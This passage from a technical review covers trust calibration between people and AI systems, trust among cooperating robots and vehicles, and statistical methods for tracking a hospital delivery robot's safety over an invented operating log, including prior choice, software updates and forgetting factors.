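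This last rule excludes models shown only to fit the data used to build them. Because only papers that included validation were accepted, the 101 papers can't be used to estimate how common validation is. The other 1,328 papers left after removing duplicates didn't necessarily lack validation, since many were about other subjects, such as cybersecurity and social networks.

The review finds that research has concentrated on people's trust in robots and neglected robots' own judgements about trust. It adds that robots seldom use trust models to decide what to do, although researchers have recently begun to build some that do. Vinanzi and colleagues also argue that models need to go beyond fixed measures of performance and include how trust recovers after a failure, how it is reciprocated and how social signals affect it.

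### Measuring the gap: the CRiDiT testbed

Checking whether trust is calibrated requires comparing an estimate of trust with an estimate of trustworthiness. In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a system that calculates both while a person works with an AI. They tested it on a chatbot, but the same structure could apply to a robot.

The machine's trustworthiness score comes from evidence about its answers, combined with a version of Dempster–Shafer theory that redistributes conflicting evidence instead of discarding it. The human trust score is an opinion in subjective logic. It depends mostly on whether the person accepts or rejects each answer, which has a weight of about 85%, and partly on the person's ratings, which have the other 15%. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and the gap is

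gap = human trust − machine trustworthiness

The system treats trust as calibrated if the gap is within 0.06 of zero for legal work, 0.07 for financial work or 0.08 for hiring. A larger positive gap means over-trust, and a larger negative gap means under-trust. In either case, the system displays a warning or reassurance, and a prompt can make the chatbot correct or explain its answer.

Fifteen people took part, five for each kind of task, which produced 144 recorded steps. A hidden researcher sometimes inserted flaws into the chatbot's answers and judged how serious they were. These are some of the steps from one session on legal work:

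| Event | Human trust | Machine trustworthiness | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.658 | 0.925 | −0.267 |
| The researcher inserts a flaw | 0.658 | 0.730 | −0.072 |
| The participant's trust rises | 0.876 | 0.730 | +0.146 |
| The researcher inserts a second flaw | 0.876 | 0.492 | +0.384 |
| The participant reacts to the flawed answer | 0.650 | 0.492 | +0.158 |

The largest gap arises partly because the system lowers the machine's score before the participant has seen the flawed answer. It therefore reports over-trust in someone who has had no chance to react. A robot with a similar monitor should compare the two scores only after the person has seen what happened.

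The gap between a participant's initial trust and the machine's initial score also has little to do with the participant. Ding and colleagues set the machine's initial score to the language model's result on a general knowledge test, 0.925, while participants' initial trust ranged from 0.540 to 0.746. All 15 sessions therefore began in under-trust, although nobody knew how well the chatbot would do the task. The equivalent mistake for a robot would be to use its score on a standard set of pictures as the starting point for trust in a crowded corridor.

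The bands did not work as intended either. The gap was outside its band on 71.5% of steps. Ding and colleagues chose the narrowest band for legal work so that the system would react most readily there. But legal work had the lowest share of steps outside the band (64%, compared with 69% for hiring and 82% for financial work), because the gaps in legal sessions were smaller.

Participants' trust scores stayed the same after 16 of the 25 events in which the chatbot got worse. The standard warning, when it appeared alone, left the score unchanged on 21 of 26 over-trust steps. Corrections narrowed the gap between the person's trust and the machine's score on all 6 over-trust steps where the chatbot received one, while explanations that added context did so on only 1 of 4. However, the system automatically raises the machine's score when an answer is corrected, because it counts a correction as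 evidence in the machine's favour. In 3 of the 6 cases, the person's trust rose too. The gap narrowed mainly because of this scoring rule, so the results are weak evidence that corrections help people judge a machine better.

Ding and colleagues chose the weights by hand to produce plausible behaviour, and they acknowledge that they neither derived them from data nor tested other values. Different weights can change whether the same user counts as over-trusting the same chatbot. The formulas give a flaw a starting weight of 0.7 against the chatbot, so one flaw of the greatest severity lowers its score from 0.925 to about 0.73. If the starting weight were 0.5, with the difference added to uncertainty, the score would fall only to about 0.81. A lawyer whose trust is 0.80 would be over-trusting the chatbot in the first case and calibrated in the second.

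A hospital could avoid some of this arbitrariness by measuring trust and trustworthiness in the same units. It could ask nurses how many times in 100 the robot would stop in time and compare their answers with the sensor test. The band would still have to allow for measurement error. With 95 successes in 100 trials, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 89% to 98%, so a band of 0.06 is no wider than the uncertainty in the robot's score alone. Guo and Yang's typical error of 0.072 in predicting human trust would add further uncertainty.

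Subtracting one score from the other also works badly for rare failures. Suppose a robot has 5 hazardous failures per 1,000 missions, but a nurse believes it only just meets its target of 1 per 1,000. The scores are 0.995 and 0.999, so the gap is 0.004, well within any of the bands, even though hazardous failures are five times as frequent as she thinks. For hazardous failures, the hospital should compare the failure rates as a ratio.

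### Robots that rate one another

Like people, robots that share information have to decide which of the others to rely on. If one delivery robot reports that a corridor is clear and another reports a patient on the floor, a third robot on its way there needs a rule for choosing which report to act on.

*Collaborative Trustworthiness for Good Decision Making in Autonomous Systems* (Saidi, Schmickler and colleagues, 2025) ranks vehicles by the quality of their sensor data, so that a vehicle can rely on others with a better view. One vehicle ranks above another if it is at least as good in every attribute, such as its coverage of a crossing and how large a pedestrian appears in its camera image, and better in at least one. If each vehicle is better in a different attribute, neither ranks above the other. Under the "two-expert" rule, a vehicle changes its conclusion only if two higher-ranked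 vehicles disagree with it.

In one example, five cars approach a crossing with a pedestrian on it. Three detect the pedestrian, but the two with the worst ranks don't. The two-expert rule corrects both mistakes. Requiring three experts to agree corrects them under only one of the three possible orderings of the cars, because the third expert may be one of the cars that missed the pedestrian.

Saidi and colleagues also simulated groups of 20 vehicles in which 52.7% of the initial beliefs were wrong. They report that the two-expert rule corrected 50.8% and introduced 2% new errors, while majority voting corrected only 8% and introduced 50%. These percentages can't all be shares of the same total, since only 47.3% of the beliefs were initially right. Majority voting would still be expected to do worse here, because it spreads mistakes when most voters are wrong. In a group of vehicles with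 low error rates, between 0 and 22%, it did better than the two-expert rule.

The simulation also assumes that vehicles with better attributes make fewer errors, which a designer would need to establish. A robot with an excellent camera and faulty software would rank highly and mislead the rest. The assumption that errors are independent is just as important. If two experts each miss 5% of pedestrians, and their errors are independent, both miss the same pedestrian 1 time in 400. If low sun blinds both cameras at once, both could miss the pedestrian as often as 1 time in 20. All the lower-ranked vehicles then adopt the error, including any that had seen the pedestrian. It would be safer to let experts add a person to another robot's picture of the corridor but never remove one.

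*Votes among vehicles.* A ranking also doesn't protect against a vehicle that sends false reports. Asavisanu, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *CATS*, staged an attack in which one car reported a non-existent vehicle running a red light, which could make another car brake suddenly and cause a rear-end collision. In their system, cars check one another's reports against their own sensors. A car votes for another if the report matches, votes against it if the report is clearly wrong, and doesn't vote if it can't see the reported location.

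A central authority collects the votes and classifies each car as trusted, untrusted or banned. Other cars don't act on an untrusted car's reports, but they still check them so that the car can earn back its reputation. Cars also compare reports from several trusted neighbours and reject the reports that are in the minority.

Limits on voting make it harder for cars to collude. A car can vote for or against the same car only once in a set period, and after voting against any car it has to wait before casting another negative vote. A ban requires negative votes in two separate time windows. Two malicious cars could still get an honest one banned, but the honest car could return before they could repeat the attack. Fixed identities prevent one attacker from posing as many cars.

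Asavisanu and colleagues simulated rush-hour traffic in Berlin and Boston, with an average of more than 27,000 cars on the road and up to 20% of them misbehaving. The system let through about 230 times fewer bad messages than the next best method and banned misbehaving cars in less than 58 seconds on average. But it also blocked about four times as many good messages as other approaches. In one set of Boston runs with 5% of cars misbehaving, it let through 0.05% of bad messages and blocked 0.7% of good ones.

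The malicious cars in the city-wide runs alternated between good and bad data but mostly voted honestly, so those results are weak evidence about collusion. The design also assumes that nobody has compromised the central authority, although an attacker who controlled it could declare any car trusted. Attacks that deceive a car's sensors directly are left out.

Honest robots can also agree on something false. Suppose all 12 of the hospital's delivery robots use the same detector, which misses patients lying under a blanket. Each robot's reports match what the others see, so they vote for one another and their reputations rise. If the hospital then buys a robot with a better detector, the others may vote against it when it reports a patient they can't detect. Voting can identify one robot with a broken sensor, but a fault that all the robots share requires a different check, such as a separate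 sensor in the corridor or a person who reviews the recordings.

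## Comparing tracking methods on one operating record

The hospital can turn a log of missions into a number in several ways, and the numbers can differ widely. In one invented log, the robot completes 2,000 missions without a hazardous failure, and then the supplier updates its software. The updated robot has a hazardous failure at mission 2,400 and no others up to mission 4,000, which is day 100 at 40 deliveries a day. The claim is still at most 1 hazardous failure per 1,000 missions, and the hospital still wants 95% confidence in it.

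| Method | Mission 2,000, before the update | Mission 2,399 | Mission 2,400, the failure | Mission 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count with a uniform prior, whole record | 86.5% | 91% | 69% | 91% |
| The same, restarted at the update | 86.5% | 33% | 6% | 59% |
| Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), whole record | 96.0% | 97% | 30% | 68% |
| The same, restarted at the update | 96.0% | 85% | 4% | 22% |
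| Count with a forgetting factor of 0.999 | 58% | 60% | 23% | 54% |

The CBI rows are for an assessor who was 80% sure beforehand that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000, and certain that it is at least 1 in 100,000.

At mission 2,000, the hospital would release the robot if it used CBI, which passes the 95% rule, but not if it used the uniform count. At mission 4,000, the methods give results from 22% to 91%, all below 95%, so the hospital would make the same decision with any of them.

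### The prior

A *uniform prior* treats every failure rate between 0 and 100% as equally likely. With *n* clean missions, the confidence in the claim is

1 − 0.999ⁿ⁺¹

which is 0.865 for 2,000 missions. With one failure in *n* missions, it is

1 − 0.999ⁿ⁺¹ − (*n* + 1) × 0.001 × 0.999ⁿ

For the whole record this gives 1 − 0.018 − 0.073, or about 91%.

Before the first mission, the uniform prior gives the claim a probability of 0.1%. A hospital that believed this figure would not let the robot into a corridor. The CBI assessor starts at 80%. Both use the same data at mission 2,000, so the whole gap between 86.5% and 96.0% comes from the difference in priors.

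After the failure the order reverses, and CBI gives the lower figure, because its worst prior now puts the 80% on the lowest rate the assessor allows. The probability of one failure, at mission 2,400 and nowhere else, is

- 0.00001 × 0.99999³⁹⁹⁹ ≈ 0.96 in 100,000 for a robot that fails once in 100,000 missions
- 0.001 × 0.999³⁹⁹⁹ ≈ 1.83 in 100,000 for a robot that only just misses the target

lowest confidence = (0.8 × 0.96) ÷ (0.8 × 0.96 + 0.2 × 1.83) ≈ 0.68

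That lowest allowed rate has an enormous effect:

| Lowest failure rate the assessor considers possible | Lowest confidence after 4,000 missions |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 | 90% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 18% |
| No limit | 0% |

Ruling out the very best robots raises the assessor's confidence after a failure, because a failure is less surprising from a moderately good robot than from a nearly perfect one. It therefore does less damage to the belief that the robot is good. Someone could misuse this by choosing the limit after seeing the failure. Salako and Muhammad want the evidence for the limit to come from before the operating data, for example from the lowest error rates that the best comparable detectors have achieved. An assessor who can't justify excluding lower rates should reduce the limit, if necessary to zero, and accept the resulting confidence.

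### The update

Using the whole record means assuming that the update did not change the failure rate, while restarting the count after the update means treating the earlier missions as worthless. Restarting lowers the result from 91% to 59% for the uniform count and from 68% to 22% for CBI. Salako and Muhammad restrict their results to the period between significant updates, so an assessor who wants to use the 68% must first argue that this update was not significant.

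The record contains almost no evidence that could settle that argument. If the update changed nothing, a single failure in 4,000 missions had an even chance of falling in the second half. The gap between 91% and 59% therefore comes from how many missions the assessor counts and is not evidence that the new software is worse.

An assessor who is 90% sure that the update made nothing worse can take a middle course, with the method for transferring evidence that Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues apply to changes of season. With the worst case from the previous section, this gives 83% on the day of the update and 88% just before the failure. Their theorem covers only records without failures. Adding the failure to the same worst case, with the same lower limit of 1 in 100,000, gives about 27%:

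(0.7 × 0.82 × 0.98) ÷ (0.7 × 0.82 × 0.98 + 0.1135 × 13.5) ≈ 0.27

A good robot has a 0.98 in 100,000 chance of producing the new version's record, and a robot just over the limit has a 13.5 in 100,000 chance. The 0.1135 accounts for both ways the new version could be bad and how well each fits the old record. So 2,000 clean missions with the old software add only about 5 percentage points to the 22% that the new version's record gives alone.

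Restarting the count erases failures as well as successes. CBI needs about 4,220 more clean missions to reach 95% if the supplier leaves the software alone, but only 1,731 if the supplier issues another update and the assessor again starts with a prior of 80%. A supplier could shorten the wait by more than two months with a trivial update. The assessor should carry the failure forward by lowering the prior, unless the supplier can show that it found and removed the cause. With a prior of 50%, the next version would need 3,270 clean missions.

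### Memory

By mission 4,000, the failure is 1,600 missions old, and a forgetting factor of 0.999 gives it a weight of 0.999¹⁶⁰⁰, or about 0.20. The weights of all 4,000 missions add up to 982. The tracker therefore counts about 0.20 failures in 982 missions, which gives 54% confidence with a uniform prior.

The tracker can reach only about 63%, even with a perfect record. The gap between its 54% and the whole-record 91% comes mostly from how much of the log each calculation uses.

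This form of forgetting also does not account for the software update. At mission 2,399 it still gives most of the weight to missions run on the old software, so its 60% figure combines results from both versions. A figure for the current software requires selecting missions by version, which no forgetting factor does.

### Declines and penalties

The over-time rule in Olszewska's worked example compares measured values from one stage to the next. The share of missions without a hazardous failure is 100% before the update and 1,999 in 2,000, or 99.95%, after it. Both values meet the 99.9% threshold, but the robot fails the rule because the share declined.

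After a perfect first stage, any failure counts as a decline. Even a robot that meets the strict engineering goal of 1 failure in 10,000 missions has an 18% chance of at least one failure in its next 2,000. Whether the robot meets the threshold also depends on where the stages begin and end. The stage containing the failure scores exactly 99.9% and passes if stages are 1,000 missions long, but scores 99.8% and fails if they are 500 missions long.

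In subjective logic, the result depends on whether the hospital applies the penalty. Without it, the 3,999 successes and one failure give a belief of 99.93%, a disbelief of 0.02% and an uncertainty of 0.05%. The corresponding Beta distribution gives 91% confidence in the claim, the same as the count with a uniform prior.

If the hospital treats the failed mission as a violation, the penalty lowers belief below the ordinary count's figure at mission 2,400, and belief recovers slowly over the following clean windows. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues describe the operator in words without giving its formula, so we can determine the direction of the change but not its size.

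They also intend the immediate penalty to apply to leading indicators. For lagging ones, such as injuries, they suggest adding the new counts at scheduled reassessments and applying the penalty only if a periodic check fails. The hospital's indicator allows 1 hazardous failure in 1,000 missions, so the check would pass and no penalty would apply. On this record, the method would only count failures. It could give an early warning only if the record included late detections or near misses.

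### What more data would settle

Suppose the updated robot completes another 6,000 clean missions, which takes 150 days, and the supplier changes nothing in that time.

| Method | Mission 4,000 | Mission 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform count, whole record | 91% | 99.95% |
| Uniform count, restarted | 59% | 99.7% |
| CBI, whole record | 68% | 99.9% |
| CBI, restarted | 22% | 99.1% |
| Forgetting factor of 0.999 | 54% | 63% |
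| CBI with no lower limit on the failure rate | 0% | 0% |

More data almost removes the disagreements about the prior and the update, provided the assessor sets a lower limit on the failure rate. If the robot were really worse than its target, further failures would move all four figures close to zero instead.

The other disagreements would remain. A tracker with a short memory would stay below its ceiling, and no number of clean missions could raise a confidence of zero. The decline between the first two stages would still be in the log. A penalised belief would climb back towards 100%, but it still wouldn't be the probability that the claim is true.

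Assuming 150 quiet days is also optimistic. If the robot is updated monthly, the hospital has to decide again what to do with earlier evidence about every 1,200 missions. For such a robot, the hospital will probably learn more by examining what each update changed than by waiting for the statistics to converge.

### Records from real robots

No published study appears to have compared these methods on the log of a real robot. The closest is *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026), which tests monitors that predict whether a robot's current run will fail. The robots used four vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. Each robot switched to a new task partway through. The study scored how well each monitor ranked failing runs above successful ones, with a score of 0.5 being no better than chance.

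After the switch, monitors frozen at their original settings scored between 0.49 and 0.58. A monitor that kept learning from each outcome scored higher with all four models. It also scored 0.044 higher than one that discarded everything at the switch and 0.031 higher than one that retrained on all past runs every 20 runs. These last two differences are small, and the study labels both comparisons exploratory.

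Still, these results are some evidence from real robots against both keeping everything and discarding everything. They also show a practical problem with automatic resets. One monitor was supposed to detect the change and reset itself, but its test needed 30 reference runs and only 15 came before the switch. It reacted for just one of the four models. A hospital that relied on such a test would have the same problem after an early update.

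The study can't show which of the hospital's figures is right, because forecasting the next failure well doesn't establish confidence in a failure rate. Zhao and colleagues came closer to the hospital's question in their 2019 work on road testing. They fitted *reliability growth models* to 51 months of Waymo's records of human drivers taking over. These models estimate a trend in the failure rate as engineers correct faults, so they can use data from many software versions without treating the versions as identical. However, they need a good number of failures to fit a trend. The hospital could use one for late deliveries or unnecessary stops, but it can't estimate a trend from one hazardous failure.

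Published logs are often too short or too sparse for a comparison. *AutoInspect* (2024) describes a walking inspection robot that worked at a research facility for seven weeks. It made two rounds each weekday, about 70 in all, and covered 13.6 km. The team logged 25 interventions, nine of them serious, such as restarting the navigation software. Even with no hazardous failures in all 70 rounds, a uniform count would give only 7% confidence in the hospital's claim.

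The team reports a mean time between interventions of 78 hours, excluding minor ones. The robot spent only 13 hours on its rounds, so this figure must include idle time. Over 49 days, it would imply about 15 interventions, or one for every 52 minutes of work. Both figures could be correct, but a hospital deciding how often it needs a technician would want the second.

Several of the interventions had the same cause, a fault in the localisation software that appeared only when the computer had run long enough to heat up and slow down. The failure rate therefore depended on the time since the last restart, and none of the methods above accounts for that.

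Many organisations don't record how much their systems are used. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) lists this among the main obstacles to measuring reliability in service, and calls for registries that publish how many systems are deployed and how many hours they operate. Until such data exist, a hospital has to choose a tracking method by reasoning about what each method does, as with the invented log.

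### Choosing a method

| Method | Speed of response | Meaning of the number | Data needed | Treatment of change | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform count | Slow after a long record | Probability that the claim is true, if the prior is accepted | 2,994 clean missions for 95% | None, unless someone restarts it | Old successes hide a new fault |
| CBI | Sharp fall after an early failure, little after a long clean record | Lowest probability consistent with the stated beliefs | 1,731 clean missions for 95%, plus evidence for the beliefs | Restart, or transfer under a "no worse than before" belief | A prior or lower limit chosen to suit the supplier |
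| Forgetting factor | Set by the factor | Confidence based mostly on recent missions | Little for an alarm, but 0.999 can never support the claim | Gradual, whatever the cause | Someone reads its ceiling as doubt about the robot |
| Stage-by-stage rule | At the end of each stage | Pass or fail | A result for each stage, with no minimum | Compares before with after | Chance variation counts as decline |
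| Opinion with penalty | Immediate after a violation | A warning score | Frequent leading indicators | Counter-evidence lowers belief at once | Someone reads the score as a probability |

For a *live alarm*, a forgetting factor or a penalty score works best, applied to leading indicators such as late detections. The hospital should set the alarm to go off when the score falls from its normal level, since the level itself means little. If the robot hits someone, as it does at mission 2,400, it should stop until a person has investigated the cause, whether the display shows 69% or 4%. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* recommends linking the detection of a change to agreed triggers for retesting the system, which keeps an alarm from being merely logged.

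At a *quarterly review*, people have time to look at more than one number. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues expect regulators and auditors to prefer periodic summaries with an audit trail to a live stream. The clearest summary is probably an ordinary count for each software version, with an interval. The updated robot has 1 hazardous failure in 2,000 missions, an observed rate of 0.5 per 1,000, with a 95% interval from about 0.01 to 2.8. The old version's interval runs from 0 to 1.8. Unlike the verdict "declined", these intervals show a committee that the updated robot might be excellent or might be at nearly three times its limit, and that the two versions could easily be equally safe.

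A *certification claim* needs a number that measures what is claimed, which rules out the penalty score and the short-memory tracker. CBI is the best of these methods when the assessor has real evidence about the design and wrote down the prior beliefs before the trial. The certifier should see the result for every defensible lower limit, using only missions that apply to the version under assessment. For the updated robot, the result is 22% or less if nobody can justify a limit above 1 in 100,000. An assessor with no defensible prior can use the classical test from the trial stage, which also sets in advance how many failures the trial allows.

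For a *redeployment* to a second hospital, for example, the assessor should start with the transfer method and then count missions at the new site separately. However, the published theorem doesn't cover the failure at mission 2,400, and because of that failure the supplier can no longer justify a schedule of growing deployments that assumes the software has no dangerous fault. The hospital should first find out what caused the failure and whether the new corridors make it more likely. If the robot hit a patient because of glare from a window, a building with more glass would be a poor choice. Until the hospital knows the cause and the risk in the new corridors, a technician should accompany the robot, and the live alarm should run from the first day.

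One robot may well need two of these methods. Suppose a robot has completed 20,000 clean missions without an update and then has a hazardous failure. The uniform count and CBI, with its lower limit of 1 in 100,000, both stay above 99.9%. These figures are reasonable for a claim about the whole period but useless as a warning of a recent fault. The tracker with a forgetting factor of 0.999 gives a clear warning, falling from 63% to 26%. But if the hospital used only that tracker, the robot would never have met the 95% rule. The hospital can use the same log for both calculations, provided it labels each figure with the missions included and the decision the figure is meant for.
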